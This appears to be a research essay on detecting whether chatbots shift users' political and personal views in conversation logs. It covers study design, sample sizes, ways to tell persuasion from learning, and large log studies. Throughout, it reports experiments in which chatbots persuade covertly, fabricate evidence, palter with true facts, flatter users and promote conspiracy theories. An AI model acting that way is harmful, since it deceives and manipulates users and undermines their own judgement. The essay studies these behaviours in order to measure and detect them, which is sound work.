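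A partial solution is to include only users who stated a view before the chatbot first replied on the subject. The chatbot version can't have affected which users are included, provided they hadn't discussed the subject with it before. It can still affect which of them state a view again, so the analyst should report how many in each group did not.

Outsiders rarely know which users a company assigned to which version. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests an alternative, a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for volunteers, which would let researchers do the random assignment themselves.

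### Topics on which the versions disagree

If two versions of the chatbot disagree about rent control but agree about congestion charges, an analyst can use congestion charges as a comparison. If support for rent control rises by 3 percentage points after an update and support for congestion charges rises by 2, the analyst would attribute the extra point to the chatbot's new position on rent control.

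This removes anything that affects both topics equally, such as an influx of left-leaning users. But it assumes that the two topics would otherwise have moved together, and a news story about rents would break that assumption. Using many topics, including some where the new version moved left and others where it moved right, is safer because news would have to favour the new version's side on most of them to produce the same pattern. The analyst also has to label what each version said in the actual conversations.

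Comparing two versions of a chatbot measures only the difference between their effects, so if both persuade users equally well that rent control works, the comparison will show no effect. Models do differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But those models came from four companies, and successive versions of one company's chatbot may be much more alike.

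### The lock-in study

Qiu and colleagues used model updates to study a question related to stance drift, whether chatbots reduce the variety of ideas that users express. They were worried about a feedback loop in which companies train a chatbot on what users write, the chatbot repeats common views back to users, and users take the repetition as independent evidence. Over time, people could become increasingly confident in a belief that began as their own guess.

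Their mathematical model has one chatbot and many users, who combine their own observations with what the chatbot tells them. The chatbot in turn learns from the users. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot > 1

A trust of 1 means giving the other party's stated belief full weight. With 100 users, the group fails if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. Even millions of users would not necessarily meet this condition, because people tend to give each person's opinion less weight in a larger group. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything else that might correct the chatbot.

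The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, then updated their own opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had instructed the simulated people to consult the authority and told them how much to trust it. Such simulations are also a poor guide to how real people change their minds.

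The evidence from real users comes from an early release of WildChat, with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated use, then had a language model list the concepts in each remaining conversation, such as "climate change". They grouped about 5.4 million concepts into a tree, with specific ideas at the bottom and broad clusters at the top. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

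Their main measure of diversity, called lineage diversity, takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and C is the number in that cluster, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of T ÷ C) ÷ log T

Diversity is 1 if every pair of concepts is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. If every pair in a tree of a million concepts shared a cluster of 1,000, diversity would be 0.5.

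Qiu and colleagues expected diversity to fall over time, and its trend to bend downwards when WildChat switched to a newer version of a model. They tested for this with a regression kink design, which fits separate curves before and after each switch. The method assumes that other influences change smoothly, so a sudden bend in the trend suggests that the update caused it. They used WildChat's switch dates, which were usually later than OpenAI's release dates. This is a good choice because it partly separates the effect of the new model from that of the publicity around its release.

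The table summarises the results. The other five measures either define diversity differently or cover a different set of messages.

| Test | Main measure | Other five measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trend over the year | Fell | Mostly fell |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trend over the year | Rose | Mixed |
| GPT-4, switch to the January 2024 version | Turned downwards | Broadly the same |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, switch to the June 2023 version | Turned downwards | All turned downwards |
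| GPT-3.5 Turbo, switch to the January 2024 version | Turned downwards | One clear downturn, four results not statistically significant |
| Heavy users, after each update | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) | All fell, two of them significantly |

The GPT-3.5 Turbo results are odd because the diversity of users' moral, political and religious concepts rose over the year, even though both updates seem to have turned the trend downwards. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the difference for these concepts. They also think users may have found more uses for the chatbot, which would increase diversity.

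The last row comes from the most careful test, which follows the most active 1% of users and controls for the individual user, the date, the language and how far users were through their time on the site. Newcomers are therefore unlikely to have caused the result. But each version of the test covers only 181 to 272 people, and the two significant results come from measures that ignore much of the tree's structure, which is why the researchers consider them secondary.

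Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped after updates. The cause might be a feedback loop, or a new version might be better at certain tasks, so that people use it for those tasks more often. The feedback explanation is also weaker if OpenAI didn't train its models on WildChat's conversations, and it may not have. The researchers reply that this doesn't matter if WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. But the two groups may differ, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn against generalising from WildChat to the average chatbot user.

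Even if updates reduced diversity, that would not show stance drift. The measure records which concepts users mention, not what they think of them, so every user could switch from opposing rent control to supporting it without changing the diversity score. The score could also fall without anyone's opinions changing, for example if half the users stopped asking about religion. And the test does not use the chatbot's position, so it cannot show whether users moved towards it.

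### How small the effect might be

The best indication so far of how large an effect a drift detector would need to find comes from a field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

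Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of opinions in a group). The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

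In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument about political campaigns. People in experiments have agreed to pay attention, while voters can ignore a message. When one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters texts from AI chatbots, only 1.7% replied. Unlike these voters, chatbot users start the conversation themselves, but usually not to hear a political argument.

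The 0.034 figure is an average over everyone in the covert group, however often the policy came up in their conversations. A log study would include only people who discussed the subject, and the effect on them could be larger. If half the group discussed the policy and the others were unaffected, the average effect on those who discussed it would be 0.068.

Long conversations about a specific belief can have a much larger effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 0.57 standard deviations after they talked to an AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade. That figure compares the same people before and after the conversation, not with a control group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Still, it suggests that a chatbot can have a large effect on someone who discusses a belief with it at length,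 even without being told to persuade them.

Ordinary chatbots could also have a smaller effect than Kalla's covert one. That chatbot always opposed the user's view, while many deployed chatbots tend to agree with users or avoid taking sides. So 0.034 is a reasonable target for a detector, but the true effect could easily be several times larger or smaller.

### How many conversations a detector needs

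Suppose an analyst compares two equal groups of users who talked to different versions of a chatbot. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. If d is the difference in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A study needs about 121 people per group to detect d = 0.36 and about 13,600 to detect d = 0.034. Detecting an effect about a tenth as large takes more than 100 times as many people because the difference is squared.

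These figures assume that the analyst measures opinions perfectly. Reliability is the share of a measurement's variation that reflects real differences between people. If reliability is 0.5 for stances inferred from text, half of the variation is noise, and the number of people needed doubles to about 27,200 per group.

However, few conversations contain a stance. At WildChat's rate of 0.27%, a study would need about 10 million conversations per group to find 27,200 that do. The table repeats the calculation for other effects.

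| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group, perfect measurement | People per group, reliability 0.5 | Conversations per group at 0.27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 121 | 242 | 90,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 1.2 million |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 27,200 | 10 million |

Ten million conversations is a lot for a researcher but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But the 0.27% covers every political subject. If one political stance in 50 were about rent control, a study of rent control alone would need about 500 million conversations per group. Each stance would also have to come from a different user, because ten remarks from one person provide less information than one remark each from ten people.

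WildChat is too small to detect the covert effect reliably. Even if its 8,602 stance-taking conversations had been randomly split into equal halves between two versions, the smallest reliably detectable effect would be about 0.085 standard deviations, two and a half times the covert effect.

Experiments can use fewer people because they measure opinions beforehand. If the answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer reduces the number of people needed by 64%, from 13,600 per group to about 4,900. This adjustment helps much less with logs. If both stances have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, the measured correlation can't exceed 0.5, and the reduction is at most 25%. The analyst would also need users who stated a view both before and after the chatbot's reply. If one conversation in 3,700 includes both, as guessed earlier, finding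 enough of them would take about 75 million conversations per group, so leaving out the first stance would require fewer conversations.

The sample size needed also depends on the design of the comparison. If the two versions take opposite sides and each moves users by 0.034, the groups differ by 0.068, and the analyst needs only a quarter as many people as for a difference of 0.034. Using a second topic as a comparison requires four times as many stances in total, because there are four groups instead of two and each must be twice as large.

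More data makes an estimate more precise but does not fix a bad comparison. If a news story moves support by 0.05 standard deviations in the same week as an update, a before-and-after comparison will count that shift as part of the update's effect, even with 100 million conversations. When the expected effect is as small as 0.034, a minor difference between the groups can be larger than the effect.

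### What a null result would mean

A log study that finds no statistically significant effect should report the range of effects compatible with its data, because the true effect may not be zero. If that range is −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, the study has ruled out an average shift as large as the one from Kalla's open conversation, but not one as large as the covert shift. A study with only a few hundred usable stances per group usually can't rule out even a moderate effect.

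The same caution applies to the lack of visible AI persuasion in elections. Tadepalli points out that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. That is evidence against a huge effect, but a one-point shift would be very hard to see when polls miss by four points.

An average near zero can also hide large changes in some users. If 10% of users moved by 0.36 standard deviations and the rest didn't move, the average would be 0.036. If half of users moved towards the chatbot's stance and half moved away by the same amount, the average would be zero. An analyst can look at groups chosen in advance, such as daily users, but each group needs its own large sample.

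A small average shift can matter when a chatbot has many users. A shift of one percentage point among 100 million people would mean a million more people on one side of a question. A company that wants to rule out drift should therefore decide beforehand how small an effect it will ignore, then collect enough data to exclude anything larger.

With random assignment and tens of millions of conversations per group, a null result would show that the two versions did not differ much, on average, in how they changed the stances of users who stated one. It would not rule out that both versions shifted users' stances equally, or that either version changed the stances of users who never stated one.

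## Telling persuasion from learning

Movement towards a chatbot's position isn't harmful in itself, because the user may have been wrong. Suppose the rent control user opposes a local cap because they think it covers newly built flats, and the chatbot correctly tells them that new buildings are exempt. If they then say the cap sounds less harmful than they thought, a stance labeller will record movement towards the chatbot, just as it would if the chatbot had lied to them. A company trying to minimise all such movement could simply have its chatbot stop correcting people.

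Persuasion is any change of view that another party's communication causes, so it can overlap with learning. A chatbot that convinces someone with accurate evidence they understand has both persuaded and taught them. The worrying cases are those where someone is persuaded without learning, and a log contains only part of the information an analyst needs to identify them.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

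In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. They call a chatbot's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it is likely to do this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in a way that tends to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is one form of manipulation.

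Rational persuasion also has to suit its audience. On this account, a chatbot that overwhelmed the rent control user with statistics they couldn't follow would be manipulating them while appearing to reason with them.

Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe it as hidden influence and also require intent. El-Sayed and colleagues cite Klenk's objection that manipulation can happen in the open. They also draw on Blumenthal-Barby, who distinguishes influence that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, from influence that counters it, for example by stirring up guilt that the person knows they feel. The main advantage of El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions for log analysis is that they concern the likely effect of an output, so the analyst doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot intended anything.

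Their paper also separates harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Someone might use sound nutritional arguments to persuade a parent to cook a healthy meal, when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The persuasion is rational, but the outcome is harmful. A chatbot might use invented statistics to talk someone into taking medicine they need, which is manipulation even though the outcome is good.

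### What BeliefShift measures

In BeliefShift, Myakala and colleagues draw a simpler line, between revision caused by evidence and drift caused by the model. Their Evidence Sensitivity Index compares how often beliefs move with and without new evidence:

index = share of evidence sessions with a move − share of no-evidence sessions with a move

A belief counts as having moved if it shifts by more than 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. If beliefs moved in 70% of sessions with new evidence and 20% of sessions without it, the index would be 0.5.

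BeliefShift uses this index to test language-model agents, not people. Its users are simulated, and annotators or another language model wrote their conversations in advance. The model under test reads a session and estimates what the user now believes, and the index records when that estimate changes. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B 0.19. The index doesn't measure the direction of the change, so a model that moved its estimate the wrong way after every piece of evidence would still get credit for responding.

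Myakala and colleagues tested models on existing conversations, so nothing those models produced could have changed a user's mind. Their results therefore can't support their claim that deployed models already reinforce users' beliefs over time.

BeliefShift's annotators worked with a list of the new factual information in each session, and a similar list for each chatbot reply would still be useful to an analyst of real logs. That list would need more detail, because BeliefShift treats evidence as either present or absent, so an anecdote would count the same as a careful study. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

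### Four replies with the same result

Suppose four users all begin with "rent control is a bad idea" and end with "maybe it works in some places", and their conversations differ only in the chatbot's reply.

- **Balanced:** It accurately describes studies in which caps helped tenants stay in their homes, and others in which landlords responded by letting fewer flats.
- **One-sided:** It accurately describes only the favourable studies.
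- **Invented:** It cites a survey showing that rents fell by 30% in one city. The survey doesn't exist.
- **Flattery:** It tells the user they are far too thoughtful to believe the usual slogans against rent control, and gives no evidence.

A stance labeller would give all four users the same labels. The table shows the results of five possible tests of learning, assuming that rent control does work in some cities.

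| Test | Balanced | One-sided | Invented | Flattery | Usable on a log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new view is more accurate | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | If the question has a known answer |
| The reply contained relevant, true evidence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Weak evidence moves users less than strong | Probably | Probably | Only if apparent strength counts | Fail | Only across many users |
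| The user can restate and question the reasons | Pass | In part | In part | Fail | Rarely |
| The user would endorse having been moved this way | Probably | Depends what they asked for | Fail | Probably not | No |

### A more accurate view

All four users pass the accuracy test because they end with the same view, and the test measures only that outcome, not how they reached it. A user who reasoned well can also fail, since accurate evidence sometimes points to the wrong conclusion.

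An analyst can apply this test to a log when a question has a settled answer, such as whether a rent cap exempts new buildings. The test is difficult to apply even to a mild claim like "rent control can work in some cities", because people disagree about what counts as working.

Where the correct answer is known, it is worth checking whether users moved towards it, because chatbots can move people towards falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Around nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments.

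| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the accuracy instruction, the chatbot raised belief about as much as it lowered it. Arguing for the truth was more effective only at producing the largest shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

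The accuracy instruction cut the increase in belief by roughly two thirds, while arguments against the theories stayed about as effective. The increase shrank partly because the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief fell in those conversations.

The fourth experiment tested newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories they were supposed to promote by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. An analyst therefore can't assume that a user who moves towards a chatbot's position is moving towards the truth, or that findings about one chatbot apply to another.

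### Relevant, true evidence

The evidence test is the easiest to apply to a log, because the log contains the chatbot's reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of checking on a large scale. In its experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models, most of which were trying to persuade them. A language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

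The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with information. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be persuasive, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a rise in agreement of about 0.3 percentage points. But the changes that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

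Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. If each claim independently had an 81% chance of being accurate, only about 12% of conversations with ten claims would have no inaccurate ones. A detector that failed every reply containing a mistake would therefore fail most long replies. Checking the claims relevant to the user's question makes more sense, especially any the user mentions when changing position.

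A one-sided reply can pass a fact-check and still mislead. In the first three conspiracy experiments, most of the claims the chatbot made for the theories were accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief in the theories rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

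To detect one-sidedness, the analyst needs a list of the main considerations on each side to check which ones the chatbot left out. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) took a similar approach, measuring how much more often a chatbot mentioned a consideration when that consideration favoured the user's initial leaning. The difference was 28.7 percentage points for an ordinary chatbot and 58.7 for one made more sycophantic. Talking to the ordinary chatbot still made people's views less polarised, so a somewhat one-sided conversation can still be useful.

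Selective evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses a user who receives examples chosen to fit their hypothesis. If the user treats the examples as a fair sample, they should become more confident, whether or not the hypothesis is right. In an experiment where people tried to work out a rule behind some numbers, an unmodified chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm their guesses, and participants' confidence rose by about 5 points. Labels of "for" and "against" would not show this kind of change in confidence.

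### Weak and strong evidence

Someone who is learning should respond more to a careful study than to a vague anecdote. An analyst has to compare many users to check for this, because a single conversation doesn't show how the user would have responded to different evidence.

*Just the Facts* found by experiment that belief in a conspiracy theory fell much less when the AI was told to argue against it without evidence or reasoning, even though the AI still said the theory was false. Roughly halving the length of the AI's replies made little difference. Both results suggest that people were responding to the content of the argument, not only to an AI disagreeing with them at length.

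People are worse at telling true evidence from false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and it did not become significantly more or less persuasive. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. So inaccurate claims did not clearly help the models persuade users, but they did little to hurt persuasion either. The user who read about the invented survey may have responded sensibly to what looked like strong evidence.

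An analyst could adapt BeliefShift's index to real users by comparing how often they change stance in a log after replies with and without good evidence. Suppose 12% actually change stance after replies with good evidence and 4% after replies without it, a gap of 8 points. With the two-way labeller from earlier, which gets 90% of messages right, the measured rates would be about 25.7% and 20.6%. Labelling errors shrink the gap to about 5 points, but if the labeller is equally accurate in both groups, they can't create a gap where none exists.

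The comparison would still be unreliable if users who ask for studies are more open to changing their minds. Random assignment would solve this, but a company would have to be careful about deliberately giving some users worse evidence.

### Restating and questioning the reasons

A user who writes "so it helps the people who already have a flat, but what about those still looking?" has understood a reason and found a problem with it, which is good evidence of learning. People rarely explain back to a chatbot what they have just read, so the absence of such a reply is only weak evidence that the user didn't learn.

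A survey or the chatbot could ask users why their views changed. *Just the Facts* asked people whose belief had fallen what they had found persuasive. Larger falls were more strongly associated with citing factual arguments than with citing rapport or stories. These explanations are useful, but people don't always know why they changed their minds.

Restating reasons also isn't enough to show that a user has learned. Someone could repeat the invented 30% figure perfectly, or fluently summarise the favourable studies without knowing that others exist. The user's questions are more informative, though they depend partly on what the user already knows.

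The test can also be too strict. Most people learn that a medicine is unsafe in pregnancy by trusting a reliable source, and few could question the trials. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that conversations with AI can correct beliefs without making people better in the long run at telling true from false. The people who gave up a false belief still learned something. The test is most useful for questions like rent control, where the user has to weigh reasons and not just remember an answer.

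### Endorsing the change

The last test is whether the user would be content if they knew how the chatbot had shifted their view. Logs can't show this because users rarely know what the chatbot left out, made up or was trying to do.

User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a chatbot has informed people or merely persuaded them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, shoppers whom a chatbot had steered towards sponsored products valued their choices at least as much as shoppers who had chosen without its persuasion. In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. An analyst would therefore learn very little from the rent control user's thumbs-up about whether the survey was real.

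Telling people about the persuasion in advance is a better test, but the results conflict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Without any notice, support rose by 12.6 points out of 100. Labeling the content as AI-generated made no real difference. When the notice also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and quoted its instructions, the increase fell to 6.3 points. But in *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds did not noticeably weaken its effect.

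The warnings may explain the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice included the chatbot's instruction to conceal its goal, which would make many people suspicious. The difference in topic may also matter, because facts can refute a conspiracy theory more decisively than they can settle a policy question. Neither study tested these explanations.

The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so people who saw the fuller notice may have rejected some good arguments along with the bad ones. The halved effect therefore doesn't prove that half of the original shift was manipulation.

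Costello and colleagues came closer to testing endorsement after the fact. In their first experiment, participants whom the chatbot had persuaded of a theory later learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. People apparently didn't want to keep a belief they had acquired this way. But the correction also gave them evidence against the theory, so the study can't separate their reaction to the deception from their reaction to the new facts.

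Whether a user would endorse a one-sided reply depends on what they wanted. Favourable studies alone are a fair answer to a request for the best case for rent control, but a user who asked whether it works would have reason to complain. The log records which of these the user asked for, and an analyst should label it.

### Questions of value

Some questions have no answer that a fact-checker could confirm. Whether rent control is fair, for example, depends on how someone weighs a tenant's security against an owner's freedom. BeliefShift classes politics and personal values, which make up half of its material, as subjects where evidence can't be verified. It still reports evidence sensitivity scores for both, but it is hard to say what a good score would mean.

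People can still learn things that matter to a question of value. The rent control user might discover who would gain from a cap and who would lose, or notice that they support limits on what water companies charge but have never worked out why rent should be different. Either discovery could reasonably change their view without proving the new one correct.

An analyst can at least separate the checkable claims in a reply, such as "landlords may let fewer flats", from value judgements, such as "that's an acceptable trade-off". If the chatbot added that every decent person supports rent control, it used social pressure, and the analyst can see this in the log without deciding whether rent control is right. *Who's in Charge?* similarly treats distorted value judgements separately from distorted beliefs about facts.

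Emotional language alone isn't a sign of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, and a tenant's story of losing their home may convey something an eviction rate doesn't. Such a story becomes misleading if the chatbot presents an unusual case as typical.

For personal disputes, the most useful check may be whether the chatbot acknowledged what it didn't know, which a reviewer can judge without deciding who is right. If a user says their sister owes them an apology, a chatbot that asks how the sister sees it gives the user something to think about, while one that calls her selfish is making a judgement it has no basis for.

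### Where persuasion and learning overlap

One objection to all these tests is that real conversations don't divide neatly into persuasion and learning. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client sound medical reasons to exercise and also shames them about their body. If the client starts running, both may have contributed, and the client may not know which mattered more.

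Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, show how much persuasion and learning overlap in everyday replies. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models on subjects taken from Reddit, including mental health, marketing and politics, then used a language model to look for 40 persuasive techniques. Of the 7,657 replies from models not instructed to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one technique. The most common was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of replies overall and in 82% of replies to questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations.

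A detector that used this list to flag persuasion would flag nearly everything, including a clear explanation of how vaccines work. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that a technique's presence doesn't mean the message persuades anyone, and their simulated users had no beliefs to change. Their finding about reflection is more useful. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, replies encouraging the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7%. A chatbot that stops encouraging users to reflect may be worth investigating, even if the reasons it gives are sound.

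The later study of AI and expert human persuaders adds to the evidence for this overlap. Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the speed and message length of human debaters, which reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The AI became less persuasive, and people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. The larger amount of information seems to have made people feel both more informed and more convinced.

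Whether they really were better informed depends on how accurate the information was, and that varied widely between models. Their feeling of having learned something isn't enough to tell, because participants in the conspiracy experiments also reported hearing more new information from the AI that promoted the theories, and some of it was new to them because the AI had made it up.

### Reporting kinds of influence

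The overlap is a serious problem for a detector that has to label each change of view as either persuasion or learning, but much less of a problem for one that reports what kind of influence was present. The second detector can score the fitness coach's advice well for evidence and badly for shaming without having to determine which of them got the client running.

Researchers can already label several kinds of influence separately. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* measures agreement, flattery and one-sided considerations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) coded real conversations message by message and found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. It also counted summaries of what the user had said, which appeared in 36.3% of messages, as sycophantic. That definition seems too broad for a general detector, because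 a chatbot can summarize just to check that it has understood.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best reason not to combine such labels into one score. Its experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In conversations about public policy, the researchers used a language model to detect eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and false promises. The cues appeared in 30.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies when the researchers told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy.

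People were less likely to change their beliefs after the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to after it disparaged other groups or encouraged doubt about their surroundings. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons. Still, a detector that counted manipulative cues would have predicted poorly who changed their mind, while one that counted only changes would have missed most of the difference in how the AI behaved. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both, and prefer a profile of a model's behaviour to a single number.

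A company could publish a similar profile for stance drift. This invented example covers 10,000 conversations in which users stated a view before and after the chatbot's reply. The last column shows movement towards the chatbot's position minus movement away from it.

| What the chatbot's reply contained | Conversations | Net movement towards the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, balanced evidence | 6,000 | 120 (2%) |
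| True but one-sided evidence, as requested | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| True but one-sided evidence, not requested | 2,000 | 40 (2%) |
| At least one important false claim | 800 | 24 (3%) |
| Flattery and no evidence | 200 | 2 (1%) |

About half of the net movement here followed accurate, balanced evidence, so a headline about 236 users drifting towards the chatbot would be misleading. The company should correct the false claims whether or not they changed anyone's stance. Readers who think a chatbot should always volunteer the other side may also count the one-sided replies that users requested as a concern.

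The number of conversations in each row is as important as the movement. Most replies contain some evidence, so most changes of view will follow evidence even if the evidence had no effect. The percentages allow a fairer comparison, but they don't show cause, because users who requested one side may already have had doubts. The flattery row is too small to interpret, because a 90% accurate labeller's errors would typically shift its total by about six in either direction.

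Real replies can also fit several rows, as when a chatbot praises the user and then cites a genuine study. The analyst should count such a reply in both rows and report that the two occurred together, because flattery may make people check the accompanying evidence less carefully.

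## What large log studies have found about chatbots and users' beliefs

Log studies have found signs that some people adopt false beliefs while talking to chatbots, but none seems to have measured how far users' stances move towards a chatbot's. The largest, *Who's in Charge?*, detected signs of a distorted belief in about one in 2,000 conversations with Claude. Two papers on 19 people who had delusions while using chatbots describe how the users and chatbots encouraged each other. In many of these conversations the chatbot agreed with what the user already thought, and a detector that only looks for users moving towards the chatbot's stance would miss this.

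### Three kinds of distortion

Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto published *Who's in Charge?* in January 2026. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort the person's belief by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressuring them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't really see it that way. Or it might distort their action by drafting a public comment that misstates their position, which they send because they are short of time.

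A conversation rarely reveals a user's values or what they do afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who could disempower a patient by controlling the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but may act entirely in the patient's interests. Similarly, if Claude invented a survey about rent control, the conversation would have the potential to distort the user's beliefs even if the user ignored the survey. The researchers counted a distortion as actual only when they found signs of it in the text, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

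### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The study covers 1,499,397 conversations with the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. An inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and ones where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.

Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected could be mild, while agreeing that the government was plotting against the user would be severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs of actual distortion. The researchers then used Clio to group and summarise similar conversations.

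| What Claude could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion | Most common mechanism | Usual course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% | Validating the user's view | Escalating |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | None detected | Judging someone's character | Stable |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% | Writing complete scripts | Stable |

At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs and 48,000 with signs that distortion had happened. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

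Opus also rated four factors that might make distortion more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Both potential and actual distortion were generally more common when these factors were stronger.

### How much the rates can bear

The researchers compared Opus's ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less informative, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. In a separate test, the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for any distortion or risk factor.

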